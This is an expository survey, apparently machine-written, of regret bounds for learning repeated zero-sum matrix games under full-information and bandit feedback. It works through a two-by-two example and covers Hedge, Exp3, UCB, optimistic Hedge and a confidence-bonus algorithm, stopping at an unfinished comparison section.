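# Full-information and bandit feedback in repeated zero-sum matrix games: regret against an adversarial opponent

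## The game, the feedback and the measures of regret

In a zero-sum matrix game, two players each pick one action from a finite list, and whatever one gains the other loses. One player picks a row in a table of numbers called the payoff matrix, the other picks a column, and the number where they cross is what the column player pays the row player. John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, the central result about these games, in 1928. A player who knows the matrix can compute an optimal strategy with a linear program.

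The row player, the learner, starts without knowing the payoffs and must learn them by playing the same game repeatedly, while the column player, the opponent, may know them perfectly. Examples in *Matrix games with bandit feedback* (O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband, 2020) include a defender of a computer network who does not know at first how likely each defence is to catch each kind of attack, and an advertiser whose clicks may come from fraudulent bots.

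While it is still learning, the learner earns less than an informed player would. This shortfall, summed over T rounds, is the regret. The main question is how fast regret has to grow with T, and the answer depends heavily on what the learner sees after each round. For most of the subject's history, the best general guarantees grew like the square root of T. Zhang (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, proved that in any fixed finite game, a learner that sees its own reward and the opponent's action can keep its regret from growing faster than the square of log T.

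### A game with two rows and two columns

The payoff matrix A = diag(2/3, 1/3) is small enough to work out by hand:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1/3 |

A learner who always plays row 1 earns nothing once the opponent notices and settles on column 2. Row 2 fares no better against column 1. The learner has to randomise, that is, to play a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over its rows. (A pure strategy puts all the probability on one row.)

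Suppose the learner plays row 1 with probability p. It earns 2p/3 on average against column 1 and (1 − p)/3 against column 2, and a hostile opponent picks the column where the learner earns less. Since 2p/3 rises with p and (1 − p)/3 falls, the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at 2p = 1 − p, so p = 1/3. The learner then earns V = 2/9 on average against either column. This is the value of the game, the largest average reward that the learner can guarantee, and the strategy that guarantees it is x* = (1/3, 2/3). Row 1 has the larger reward but gets the smaller probability, because a reward twice as large needs only half the probability to make the two averages equal.

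The same calculation from the other side gives the opponent the strategy y* = (1/3, 2/3), which holds the learner to 2/9 whichever row it plays. Write A(x, y) for the learner's average reward when the players use mixed strategies x and y. Then, for every x and every y,

A(x, y*) ≤ V ≤ A(x*, y).

A pair (x*, y*) with this property is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Von Neumann's theorem guarantees that every finite matrix game has one. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the solution for any two-by-two game whose only equilibrium is mixed. With D = A11 − A12 − A21 + A22, the value is (A11·A22 − A12·A21)/D, and row 1 gets probability (A22 − A21)/D. In the example, D = 1, so the value is again 2/9 and the probability of row 1 is again 1/3.

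The support of a mixed strategy is the set of actions it plays with positive probability. Here both supports contain every action, but in larger games an equilibrium often leaves out some rows and columns, and part of the learner's task is to find out which ones.

What does a small mistake cost? If the learner plays (1/3 + d, 2/3 − d), it earns 2/9 + 2d/3 against column 1 and 2/9 − d/3 against column 2. So an error in either direction helps against one column and hurts against the other. Let the opponent deviate too, to (1/3 + e, 2/3 − e), and multiplying out gives an average reward of exactly

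2/9 + d·e.

The learner falls short of the value only in rounds where both players deviate from equilibrium in opposite directions. Against an opponent who plays y*, the learner's errors do not reduce its expected payoff, so it can't detect them from its rewards. An opponent who knows d can always choose the column that lowers the learner's payoff.

### One round of play

In the version of the game that Zhang uses, round t runs as follows.

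1. The learner chooses a mixed strategy x_t on the basis of what it has seen so far.
2. The opponent chooses a mixed strategy y_t.
3. Chance draws a row i_t from x_t and, independently, a column j_t from y_t.
4. The learner receives a reward r_t, a noisy number whose average is the entry of A in row i_t and column j_t, together with whatever feedback the setting allows.

The noise model varies slightly between papers. Zhang requires only that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and have the right average given the past. Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization*, assume that a new random matrix with average A is drawn each round, and the reward is its entry in the chosen row and column.

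Both allow the opponent to know the true matrix A, the history of play, and even the mixed strategy x_t that the learner is about to use. Letting the opponent know x_t is a standard assumption. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, already let the environment choose its move knowing the learner's mixed strategy. This knowledge need not hurt the learner, because by von Neumann's theorem x* earns at least V against every column, even if the opponent knows the learner is playing it.

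The opponent chooses its column without knowing the draw i_t. If it knew the draw, it could answer row 1 with column 2 and row 2 with column 1. The learner in the example would then earn 0 in every round, and learning could not recover the missing 2/9.

The opponent need not be hostile or even sensible. It may play badly, change its strategy partway through, or never play some columns, and a guarantee has to cover all of these cases. The learner chooses only the row, so the opponent decides which columns the learner can explore. This is the main difference from the ordinary multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payoffs and can try any machine as often as they like.

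### What the learner sees

The settings differ most in step 4. With the richest feedback, the learner sees a noisy copy of every entry of A and the column that the opponent played, which together include everything the more limited kinds of feedback contain. Maiti and colleagues also consider a learner who sees the noisy matrix but not the column. They give the example of two rival ride-hailing firms, each of which can observe how a day turned out without knowing exactly how the other matched riders to drivers.

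An older kind of feedback gives the learner more than a single entry but less than the whole matrix. In Freund and Schapire's protocol, the learner sees after each round the reward each of its rows would have earned against the column the opponent just played. It is not told which column that was, and it learns nothing that round about the others.

The least informative feedback is the reward alone. In *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002) apply their methods to what they call an unknown game, where a player sees its own payoffs but not the other players' choices or payoffs. Such a learner need not even know that it is playing a game. If the learner also sees the opponent's column, it can match each reward to an entry of A and gradually estimate the matrix. Ito and colleagues call the learner "informed" when it sees the column and "uninformed"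 when it does not.

The table shows what each learner sees in the example game after it plays row 1 and the opponent plays column 2. It leaves out the noise.

| Feedback | What the learner sees | Studied by |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrix, action observed | All four entries, and "column 2" | Maiti and colleagues |
| Full matrix, action hidden | All four entries | Maiti and colleagues |
| Rewards of all own rows | 0 for row 1, 1/3 for row 2 | Freund and Schapire |
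| Played entry, action observed (informed) | 0, and "column 2" | O'Donoghue and colleagues; Maiti and colleagues; Zhang |
| Played entry, action hidden (uninformed) | 0 | Auer and colleagues; Ito and colleagues |

The hidden column matters in practice because rewards are noisy. Suppose every reward is either 0 or 1, and the matrix entry is the probability of a 1. Row 1 always gives a reward of 0 against column 2, but it also gives 0 one time in three against column 1. Even a learner who knew the matrix could not tell from that 0 which column it had faced.

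Sources use "full information" and "full feedback" to mean different things. For Maiti and colleagues, "full information" means the whole noisy matrix plus the opponent's column. In the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), "full feedback" means the rewards of all the learner's rows against the column played, which is much less. *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (Tsuchiya, 2026) studies a third kind of feedback, in which each player sees the exact expected payoff of each of its actions against the other's mixed strategy, with no noise and no random draw. Both players also follow learning algorithms, so the very small regrets possible in that setting do not carry over to an arbitrary opponent.

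The meaning of "bandit feedback" varies just as much. O'Donoghue and colleagues include the opponent's action in it, as do Maiti and colleagues, while the textbook defines it as the played entry alone. Ito and colleagues remark that earlier authors rarely drew the distinction. A lower bound for one "bandit" problem can therefore easily seem to contradict an upper bound for another when it does not.

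Some of the original papers set up the players differently. In O'Donoghue and colleagues' paper the learner chooses columns, and in Freund and Schapire's it minimises a loss. Swapping rows with columns converts the first setup to a row player who maximises, and replacing each loss with one minus the loss converts the second.

### Three measures of regret

The three common measures of regret each subtract the learner's total expected reward from a different benchmark. Here "sum" runs over the rounds t = 1 to T, and E denotes the average over all the randomness.

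**External regret** takes as its benchmark the best fixed strategy in hindsight, given what the opponent actually played:

R_ext = E[ max over x of sum A(x, y_t) − sum A(x_t, y_t) ].

The best fixed strategy can always be a single row. Auer and colleagues call regret against the best fixed strategy "weak regret", to distinguish it from regret against sequences that switch between actions. Ito and colleagues take the average before the maximum, which gives a slightly smaller number but does not affect what follows.

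**Nash regret** takes the value of the game:

R_Nash = T·V − E[ sum A(x_t, y_t) ].

**Pure-strategy maximin regret**, which Ito and colleagues introduced, takes the reward that the best single row guarantees. Call it V_pure, the largest over rows of the smallest entry in the row:

R_pure = T·V_pure − E[ sum A(x_t, y_t) ].

The three always come in the same order, R_pure ≤ R_Nash ≤ R_ext, and the proof takes two lines:

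- Since x* earns at least V against anything, T·V ≤ sum A(x*, y_t) ≤ max over x of sum A(x, y_t), so R_Nash ≤ R_ext.
- Since a single row is a special case of a mixed strategy, V_pure ≤ V, so R_pure ≤ R_Nash.

An upper bound on external regret is therefore also an upper bound on Nash regret. Auer and colleagues use this step to turn a bandit result into a result about games. When the game has a pure Nash equilibrium, V_pure equals V, so Nash regret and pure-strategy maximin regret are equal. When the opponent has only one column, all three regrets are equal and the game reduces to the ordinary bandit problem.

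Nine rounds of the example game show how much the three measures of regret can differ. The value benchmark is 9 × 2/9 = 2, and V_pure = 0 because each row contains a zero. The learner plays (1/2, 1/2) throughout, while the opponent plays column 1 twice and column 2 seven times. The learner expects 1/3 in each column 1 round and 1/6 in each column 2 round, for a total of 11/6. Playing row 1 in every round would have earned 4/3, and playing row 2 in every round would have earned 7/3. External regret is therefore 7/3 − 11/6 = 1/2, Nash regret is 2 − 11/6 = 1/6, and pure-strategy maximin regret is −11/6. The next table adds three other courses of play.

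| Learner's strategy | Opponent's nine columns | Expected reward | External | Nash | Pure-strategy maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/2) | column 1 twice, column 2 seven times | 11/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 | −11/6 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | column 2 always | 3/2 | 3/2 | 1/2 | −3/2 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | column 1 always | 3 | 3 | −1 | −3 |
| (1/3, 2/3) | column 2 always | 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Pure-strategy maximin regret is useless in this game. No entry is negative, so a learner cannot do worse than V_pure = 0. The measure is informative in games with a pure equilibrium, or with a pure strategy nearly as good as an equilibrium strategy.

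External and Nash regret disagree in the last row. The learner plays the equilibrium and has zero Nash regret, but it earns 2/9 a round against an opponent who always plays column 2, when row 2 would have earned 1/3. Its external regret over T rounds is therefore T/9. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether one wants the learner to exploit weak opponents, since only external regret counts the gains it misses. Freund and Schapire list, among the drawbacks of playing the equilibrium, that the opponent may not be fully adversarial and the learner might be able to earn much more than the value of the game.

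Maiti and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors to argue for Nash regret, scoring a win 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, so that V = 0. For any learner whose external regret stays below a certain fixed fraction of T, they construct an opponent who drives that regret up to order √T, but whose own losses to the learner grow in proportion to T. In their analogy, a firm that tries to increase its rival's regret ends up with 25% of a market the two could have split evenly. An opponent who cares about its own reward would not play this way.

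The argument is persuasive when the opponent is a self-interested rival, but less so when the "opponent" is weather or traffic, which has no interests. Nash regret also has a practical advantage. Its benchmark is a fixed number that the opponent cannot change, and it is the measure that can stay far below √T against every opponent, given the right feedback.

### Worst-case and instance-dependent bounds

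A statement such as "regret grows like √T" can mean two different things, and much apparent conflict in the literature comes from mixing them up. A worst-case bound holds for all matrices of a given size at once. O'Donoghue and colleagues define the worst-case regret of an algorithm as the maximum of its regret over a whole family of matrices, so the bound may contain n, m and T but nothing about the particular game. An instance-dependent bound has a constant that varies with the matrix. Zhang's has the form

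R_Nash ≤ C(A)·(log(eT))² for every T ≥ 1,

where C(A) is finite for each A but can be as large as the matrix makes it.

Auer and colleagues explain the difference between instance-dependent and worst-case bounds by the order in which the game and T are fixed. An instance-dependent bound applies to a fixed game as T grows, whereas a worst-case bound must also hold for games chosen after T to be as hard as possible for that number of rounds.

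The simplest illustration has two rows, whose average rewards differ by a gap Δ, and one column. Telling the rows apart takes roughly log T/Δ² plays of the worse row, each of which loses Δ, so the regret is about log T/Δ. With Δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, this is about 138. If someone who knows that T is a million sets Δ = 0.001, the formula gives 13,800, which is impossible because playing the worse row in every round would lose only 1,000. A million rounds are barely enough to distinguish the rows at this gap, so the learner often picks the wrong one and loses some constant fraction of 1,000, which is √T. The same learner therefore has regret of about log T/Δ when Δ stays fixed as T grows, and of order √T when Δ is chosen according to T.

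Matrix games have gaps too, but their definition depends on the purpose. For games with two rows and two columns, Maiti and colleagues use the smallest difference between two entries that share a row or a column, which is 1/3 in the example. When Ito and colleagues compare the learner with the best single row, they use V − V_pure, which is 2/9 in the example. A game is easy when its gaps are large, so diag(2/3, 1/3) is easy by both definitions.

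A regret bound is polylogarithmic if it grows no faster than a fixed power of log T. The next table compares such growth with √T, using natural logarithms and omitting all constants. The 2T/9 column shows what a learner loses in the example game by always playing row 1 against column 2.

| Rounds T | 2T/9 | √T | (log T)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 2,222 | 100 | 85 |
| 10^6 | 222,222 | 1,000 | 191 |
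| 10^8 | 22,222,222 | 10,000 | 339 |

Each hundredfold increase in T multiplies √T by ten. Going from a million rounds to a hundred million does not quite double (log T)², and at a hundred million √T is about 29 times as large as (log T)². The two are close at ten thousand rounds, and at one thousand (log T)² is larger, at 48 compared with 32 for √T.

Large constants can make the crossing point come much later. If C(A) were 100, the log-squared bound would be about 8,500 at ten thousand rounds and 34,000 at a hundred million, larger than √T in every row of the table. It would drop below √T only between one billion and ten billion rounds.

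## 1957 to 2015: the square-root rate under both kinds of feedback

In 1957 James Hannan, a statistician at Michigan State University, proved that a player in a repeated game can drive its average regret to zero whatever the opponent does. *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010) describes his strategy as a smoothed best response to the past. The player counts how often the opponent has played each column and favours the rows that do well against those frequencies, without committing entirely to the best one.

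The smoothing is essential. Playing the exact best response to past frequencies is called fictitious play, and an opponent who can do the same counting can exploit it. In the example game diag(2/3, 1/3), fictitious play picks row 1 if column 1 has come up at least half as often as column 2, and row 2 otherwise. An opponent who knows this answers row 1 with column 2 and row 2 with column 1, so the learner earns nothing in any round. Column 2 then comes up about twice as often as column 1, and either row, played throughout, would have earned about 2T/9, so the regret grows in proportion to T. *Conditional Universal Consistency* credits Hannan and David Blackwell with the first rules that avoid this outcome, and notes that every such rule must sometimes randomise.

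The square-root rate dates back to the earliest results. According to Gilliland's *Approximation to Bayes Risk in Sequences of Non-Finite Decision Problems*, Hannan's strategies have average regret of order 1/√T, uniformly over everything the opponent might play, so their total regret is of order √T.

Blackwell reached a similar conclusion from geometry. In his 1956 papers, he studied when a player in a game with vector payoffs can steer the average payoff into a given set. This gives a regret guarantee if the vector has one component per row, equal to how much more that row would have earned than the player did, and the player steers the average to where no component is positive. Hannan later recalled that he had not seen that Blackwell's theory applied to his own problem.

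### Hedge

Freund and Schapire point out that Hannan's algorithm needs the whole payoff matrix in advance. Their own algorithm needs only the rewards of all the learner's rows after each round. They had introduced it as Hedge in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (1996), for the problem of dividing resources among several options. Hedge adapts a rule that Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth devised for combining predictions.

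Let g_t(i), a number between 0 and 1, be the reward that row i would have earned in round t. Hedge keeps a weight w(i) for every row.

1. Start with every weight equal to 1.
2. In each round, play row i with probability x_t(i) = w(i)/W_t, where W_t is the sum of the weights.
3. After the round, multiply each w(i) by exp(η·g_t(i)), where η is a small positive number, the learning rate.

In the example game with T = 10,000 and η of about 0.0098, Hedge starts at (1/2, 1/2). A hostile opponent plays column 2, which raises the weight of row 2 relative to row 1 by a third of a percent a round, and Hedge reaches the equilibrium strategy (1/3, 2/3) after about 212 rounds. Over those rounds it does about 6 worse in total than if it had received the value of the game every round. From then on, the opponent's best column keeps switching and Hedge's strategy stays close to equilibrium.

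The regret bound comes from tracking the total weight W_t. By the update rule,

W_{t+1}/W_t = sum over i of x_t(i)·exp(η·g_t(i)).

For any z ≤ 1, exp(z) is at most 1 + z + 0.72z². Write G_t for the learner's expected reward in round t, and S_t for the sum over i of x_t(i)·g_t(i)². Since ln(1 + u) ≤ u, the logarithm of the ratio is at most η·G_t + 0.72η²·S_t. Adding up all the rounds, and using W_1 = n, gives

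ln(W_{T+1}/n) ≤ η·(sum of G_t) + 0.72η²·(sum of S_t).

On the other side, the total weight is at least the weight of the best row k alone, so

ln(W_{T+1}/n) ≥ η·(sum of g_t(k)) − ln n.

Putting the two together and dividing by η,

regret ≤ (ln n)/η + 0.72η·(sum of S_t).

The first term comes from starting with equal weights on n rows, and the second comes from reacting too strongly to single rounds. Rewards are at most 1, so S_t ≤ 1 and the second term is at most 0.72ηT. Setting η = √(ln n/(0.72T)) makes the first term equal to this bound, and the regret is at most 1.7√(T ln n).

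Freund and Schapire's more careful analysis gives a regret bound of √(2T ln n) + ln n. With n = 10 and T = 10^6, this is 2,148, or about 0.002 per round. In *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999), they stress that their bounds hold for any opponent and for every finite number of rounds, not just in the limit. The bound does not depend on the number of columns, and it depends on the number of rows n only through ln n, so squaring n multiplies the main term by only √2.

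### Exp3 and importance weighting

A learner who sees only its own reward can't run Hedge, because it doesn't know what the other rows would have earned. Auer and colleagues solved this by giving Hedge an estimated reward for every row. If the learner plays row i with probability x_t(i) and receives the reward r_t, the estimate is r_t/x_t(i) for that row and 0 for every other row. This is called importance weighting, and it gives a reward more weight when its row was less likely to be played.

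The estimate is right on average. Row i comes up with probability x_t(i) and then has the estimate g_t(i)/x_t(i), and otherwise the estimate is 0, so the average is

x_t(i)·g_t(i)/x_t(i) + (1 − x_t(i))·0 = g_t(i).

Suppose the learner in the example game plays (1/3, 2/3) against column 2, where row 2 earns 1/3. It estimates row 2's payoff as 1/2 when it plays row 2, which happens with probability 2/3, and as 0 when it plays row 1. The average estimate is 1/3, which equals row 2's actual payoff.

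The individual estimates are much noisier than the rewards, and this is where the extra regret comes from. The average *square* of the estimate is g_t(i)²/x_t(i), which is large for rows that the learner seldom plays. In the Hedge bound, S_t now uses the estimates, and its average is the sum over i of

x_t(i)·g_t(i)²/x_t(i) = g_t(i)².

The probabilities cancel, leaving an unweighted sum over the n rows, which can be as large as n. With full-information feedback, S_t was a weighted average and could not exceed 1. Replacing 1 by n in the second term of the bound and retuning η changes the rate from √(T ln n) to √(nT ln n).

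One difficulty remains. The inequality for exp(z) needs z ≤ 1, and an estimate can be huge when x_t(i) is tiny. Auer and colleagues therefore mix in a little uniform play. Their algorithm, Exp3 (short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation"), plays row i with probability

x_t(i) = (1 − γ)·w(i)/W_t + γ/n,

and uses the learning rate η = γ/n. No estimate can then exceed n/γ, so η times the estimate never exceeds 1. The uniform play costs up to γT, the noise in the estimates costs 0.72γT, and the starting term is now (n ln n)/γ. The best γ gives a regret of at most 2.63√(nT ln n).

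For n = 10 and T = 10^6, the best γ is about 0.0037. The learner plays uniformly in roughly 3,700 of the million rounds, and a single reward of 1 from a rarely played row can be counted as 2,700 in the weight update. The regret bound is 12,620, nearly six times the bound for Hedge.

These guarantees are for the regret averaged over the learner's own randomisation. In a single run, Exp3's regret can reach about T^(3/4), or some 32,000 here, because the noise in its estimates accumulates. Auer and colleagues introduced a variant, Exp3.P, that adds a margin for uncertainty to each estimate and keeps the regret near √(nT) with high probability.

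They also applied the method directly to unknown matrix games. Their learner knows only the number of rows and the range of the payoffs, and it runs a version of Exp3 that restarts with a new γ whenever the estimated reward of the best row outgrows the current guess. Its total expected reward is at least

T·V − 10.5√(nT ln n) − 13.8n − 2n ln n.

In the running example, this bounds the Nash regret by about 50,500. Not knowing T in advance makes the constant four times larger. The bound holds however many columns the opponent has. The theorem also requires the bounds to hold against an opponent who reacts to the history of play, and Auer and colleagues leave that check to the reader as an "easy but lengthy task".

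### How far the bounds can be improved

No algorithm can do much better in the worst case, even with complete feedback. Take a game with ten rows and 1,024 columns, one for each possible pattern of zeros and ones, and let the opponent choose columns uniformly at random. Each row then earns 1 with probability 1/2 in each round, independently of the others, so any learner's expected total after a million rounds is 500,000. Each row's total has the same mean and a standard deviation of 500, and the largest of the ten totals is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Every algorithm therefore has an expected external regret of about 770. For larger n, this regret grows like √(T ln n), which matches Hedge's regret up to a constant factor.

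Knowing the matrix would not help in this example, because the regret comes from the randomness of the draws. The example also provides no information about Nash regret, because one column has payoff 0 in every row, so the value of the game is 0 and the learner's total payoff is half a million above it.

For bandit feedback, Auer and colleagues proved that the worst-case regret is at least √(nT)/20 whenever T ≥ n. In their proof, one row, chosen at random, has payoff 1 with probability 1/2 + ε, and the others have payoff 1 with probability 1/2. Distinguishing the better row from another takes about 1/ε² plays, so searching n rows takes about n/ε² rounds. If ε is about √(n/T), the search lasts the entire game, and the learner's regret is a constant fraction of εT, which is of order √(nT). For n = 10 and T = 10^6, their proof uses ε ≈ 0.0008. A learner that never found the better row would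 have regret 791, and by the theorem every algorithm has worst-case regret of at least 158.

This construction does apply to Nash regret, because it is a matrix game with a single column. In such a game, Nash and external regret are equal, and observing the opponent's action gives the learner no information. A learner who sees a noisy copy of the entire column each round avoids the factor n but still has regret of order √T when the gap is about 1/√T, as in the earlier example with two rows.

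| n = 10, T = 10^6 | All own rows' rewards | Own reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Hedge | Exp3 |
| Upper bound | √(2T ln n) + ln n = 2,148 | 2.63√(nT ln n) = 12,620 |
| Worst-case lower bound | about 770 | √(nT)/20 = 158 |
| Upper bound at T = 10^8 | 21,462 | 126,200 |

The lower bound in the last column is smaller only because its constant is loose. Its order, √(nT), is larger than the full-information order, and Auer and colleagues note that it rules out any bandit regret bound of the form O(Tᵃ(ln n)ᵇ) with a < 1. Bandit feedback therefore increases worst-case regret by a factor of about √n. Regret grows as √T in both columns, so a hundred times as many rounds means ten times the regret.

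The upper bound for Exp3 exceeded the lower bound by a factor of √(ln n), and Auer and colleagues listed closing this gap as an open problem. Jean-Yves Audibert and Sébastien Bubeck closed it in 2009. In one version of their algorithm, a row's probability falls as the inverse square of its estimated deficit, whereas in Exp3 it falls exponentially. This change raises the starting term from ln n to about √n but lowers the noise term from n to about √n. The bound depends on the square root of their product, which drops from n ln n to n, so the worst-case regret is of order √(nT), matching the lower bound up to a constant factor.

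### Logarithmic regret in stochastic bandits

Those lower bounds are for the worst case. In a fixed game, regret can be much smaller, at least when there is only one column. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins showed in 1985 that a gambler facing slot machines with fixed, unknown reward distributions can keep regret to order ln T, and that no strategy does better asymptotically. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) surveys both this stochastic problem and the adversarial one that Exp3 solves.

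The best-known algorithms of this type use upper confidence bounds, or UCB. The version in Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, gives each row the index

average reward so far + √(2 ln t/N),

where N is the number of times the learner has played the row, and plays the row with the highest index. The added term is wide enough that the true average rarely lies outside it on either side. A row that is worse than the best by a gap Δ can therefore win only while twice the added term is at least Δ, and this means N ≤ 8 ln T/Δ². Each of those plays costs Δ. The regret is then at most about 8 ln T/Δ for every worse row, plus a small constant.

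With ten rows, nine of them worse than the best by 0.1, this bound is about 9,950 after a million rounds, not far below Exp3's 12,620. After a hundred million rounds it is about 13,300, while Exp3's bound has risen to 126,200. The constant 8 is larger than it needs to be. If the best row yields 1 with probability 0.6 and the rest with probability 0.5, Lai and Robbins's asymptotic formula gives about 610 at a million rounds.

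A simpler method, ε-greedy, also works. It plays a random row with a small probability that shrinks like 1/t, and otherwise plays the row that looks best. It needs a number d no larger than the smallest gap. Cesa-Bianchi gives its regret in round t as order n/(dt), which adds up to order (n/d)·ln T. He found the method sensitive to bad tuning.

UCB's guarantee does not carry over directly to a game with many columns, even though the matrix and the Nash benchmark V are fixed, as the slot machines are. UCB averages a row's rewards, and in a game those averages depend on which columns the opponent chose. An equilibrium may also require the learner to mix rows in exact proportions, which it knows only to within about 1/√t after t rounds of noisy data. In the example game, an opponent who knows the direction of the error can make the learner lose an amount proportional to it, and losses of 1/√t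 in round t add up to about 2√T. Beating the square-root rate in games therefore takes more than identifying the good rows quickly.

### Self-play with exact feedback

Regret can stay bounded over any number of rounds if the learner can choose its opponent's algorithm. This setting, in which both players follow prescribed rules, is called self-play and is used mainly to compute equilibria. If the two players' external regrets sum to R after T rounds, neither player can gain more than R/T by deviating from the pair of average strategies. Two Hedge players with regret of order √T therefore approach equilibrium at the rate 1/√T.

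Two players can improve on the square-root rate with the exact, noiseless feedback that Tsuchiya studies. He credits Constantinos Daskalakis, Alan Deckelbaum and Anthony Kim (2011) with the first algorithm whose regret is logarithmic in T when both players use it. Work by Alexander Rakhlin and Karthik Sridharan (2013) and by Vasilis Syrgkanis and colleagues (2015) then led to a regret bound of order log(nm), which does not depend on T.

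The algorithm, optimistic Hedge, is Hedge with the latest feedback counted twice, as a guess that the next round will resemble the last. Its regret bound is (ln n)/η, plus a penalty of η times the squared changes in the feedback from round to round, minus a term proportional to 1/η times the squared changes in the player's own strategy. The feedback changes only when the opponent's strategy changes, so if both players run the algorithm, each player's subtracted term offsets the other's penalty. With a small constant η the penalties cancel out, and the two regrets sum to at most (ln n + ln m)/η. The sum of the regrets can never be negative in a zero-sum game, which limits how much both players' strategies change over the whole game and so bounds each regret separately.

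In November 2026 Tsuchiya proved that bounds of this size are the best possible for deterministic algorithms. For any pair of deterministic algorithms, there is a matrix on which the larger of the two players' regrets is at least min(T, log₂ min(n, m))/24. When the players have equally many actions, this lower bound matches the regret of optimistic Hedge up to a constant factor. If each player also knows how many actions the other has, the best achievable regret is of order √(log n · log m) for a wide range of matrix sizes.

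The proof builds the matrix while the two algorithms play. Each round adds a simple matrix that leaves all earlier feedback unchanged, so the algorithms would have behaved the same way had the final matrix been there from the start. Each addition increases the sum of the regrets by a constant. Each round also uses up about half of the remaining rows and columns, so the bound stops growing after a logarithmic number of rounds. Tsuchiya obtained the final construction with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. It is not known whether randomised algorithms can do better.

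In one of his examples, the first player has only two actions, and the players cooperate by using each other's feedback. The first player plays each action once in the first two rounds, after which both players know the whole matrix. They compute the same equilibrium and play it from the third round on. Neither player's regret ever exceeds 4, however many actions the second player has.

An arbitrary opponent need not move slowly, and nothing guarantees that its strategy changes will offset the learner's penalty. If it switches columns at random, the last round doesn't help predict the next, so the penalty is a constant times η in every round, and with a constant η the bound grows in proportion to T. Lowering η to balance the terms brings back √T. Tsuchiya cites a result of Syrgkanis and colleagues that shows the same contrast for ordinary Hedge. For any fixed learning rate, there is a zero-sum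 game in which a best-responding opponent forces Hedge's regret up to order √T. Noise is a separate obstacle, but it doesn't always prevent faster rates in self-play. Zhang notes that Ito and co-workers obtained logarithmic regret from bandit feedback in 2025 when both players follow prescribed algorithms and the only equilibrium is pure.

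## 2021: optimism with an unknown matrix

Exp3 does not use the fact that the matrix stays the same from round to round, and it ignores the opponent's column even when the learner can see it. In 2021, O'Donoghue and colleagues published an analysis of learners that use both the fixed matrix and the observed column. The paper had circulated in 2020 as *Stochastic matrix games with bandit feedback* (O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband). They study the informed learner, which sees the column as well as its own reward, and measure its Nash regret. The matrix entries lie between 0 and 1, and the noise has tails no heavier than those of a standard normal variable.

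Maiti and colleagues credit them with the first study of matrix games under this kind of feedback. *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (Wei, Hong and Lu, 2017) is a close precedent in a larger class of games, where play also moves between states. It proved regret sublinear in T, relative to the value of the game, against an arbitrary opponent.

Some of the applications have no real opponent. In a clinical trial, for instance, a doctor may have to choose a treatment before learning a patient characteristic that affects how well the treatment works. Treating nature as the column player gives the doctor a strategy that is robust to whichever patients arrive.

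### A confidence bonus on every entry

The algorithm extends UCB from slot machines to matrices. Let N(i, j) be the number of earlier rounds in which the players chose row i and column j, and let L = ln(2nmT²). In each round, the learner does the following:

1. For every entry, it computes the average of the rewards seen there, or 0 if there are none.
2. It adds the bonus √(2L/max(1, N(i, j))) to each average. The result is an inflated matrix Ã.
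3. It solves Ã as if it were the true game, using a linear program, and plays the resulting maximin strategy x_t.

In the example game diag(2/3, 1/3) with T equal to a million, the bonus starts at 7.7, far above any possible payoff, and an entry must be observed about 5,900 times before its bonus falls to 0.1. After 90,000 rounds, if the four entries have come up in their equilibrium proportions and the averages are exactly right, the bonuses are 0.077 for the top left entry, 0.039 for the bottom right and 0.055 for the other two. The inflated matrix then has a value of 0.272, against a true value of 0.222, and its maximin strategy plays row 1 with probability 0.315 instead of 1/3. An opponent who knows this plays column 1, and the learner's expected payoff in that round is 0.012 below the true value.

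### The regret proof

The proof bounds the shortfall in each round by the uncertainty about the entry played, and then adds up the uncertainty.

The bonuses are wide enough that, with probability at least 1 − 1/T, every average stays within one bonus of its true entry for the whole game. If any average does not, the learner loses at most T in total, so this case adds at most 1 to the expected regret. If they all do, every entry of Ã is at least as large as the corresponding entry of A. The equilibrium strategy x* therefore earns at least V in the inflated game too, so the inflated value Ṽ_t is at least V.

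Next comes the opponent. Since x_t is the maximin strategy for Ã, it earns at least Ṽ_t in the inflated game against any column strategy, including the y_t that the opponent actually uses. Putting the two facts together,

V − A(x_t, y_t) ≤ Ṽ_t − A(x_t, y_t) ≤ Ã(x_t, y_t) − A(x_t, y_t).

The right-hand side is the average amount by which Ã overstates the entry that comes up. The observed average for an entry may already be one bonus too high, and the learner adds another, so the overstatement is at most two bonuses. This argument does not depend on how the opponent picked y_t, so the bound holds even against an opponent who knows both A and x_t. In the example above, the overstatement is 0.062, about five times the actual shortfall of 0.012.

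It remains to add up the bonuses. An entry that comes up N times contributes at most √(2L) times

1 + 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√(N − 1),

which is at most 2√N. The counts of the nm entries add up to T, and the sum of their square roots is largest when they are all equal, at √(nmT). Hence

R_Nash ≤ 1 + 4√2·√(nmT·ln(2nmT²)).

The published theorem has the constant 2 instead of 4√2 (about 5.7). Its proof counts one bonus per round, although the overstatement can reach two bonuses, and drops a factor of √2 in the summation. Correcting both steps gives 4√2 and leaves the order √(nmT log T) unchanged.

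### Comparison with Exp3

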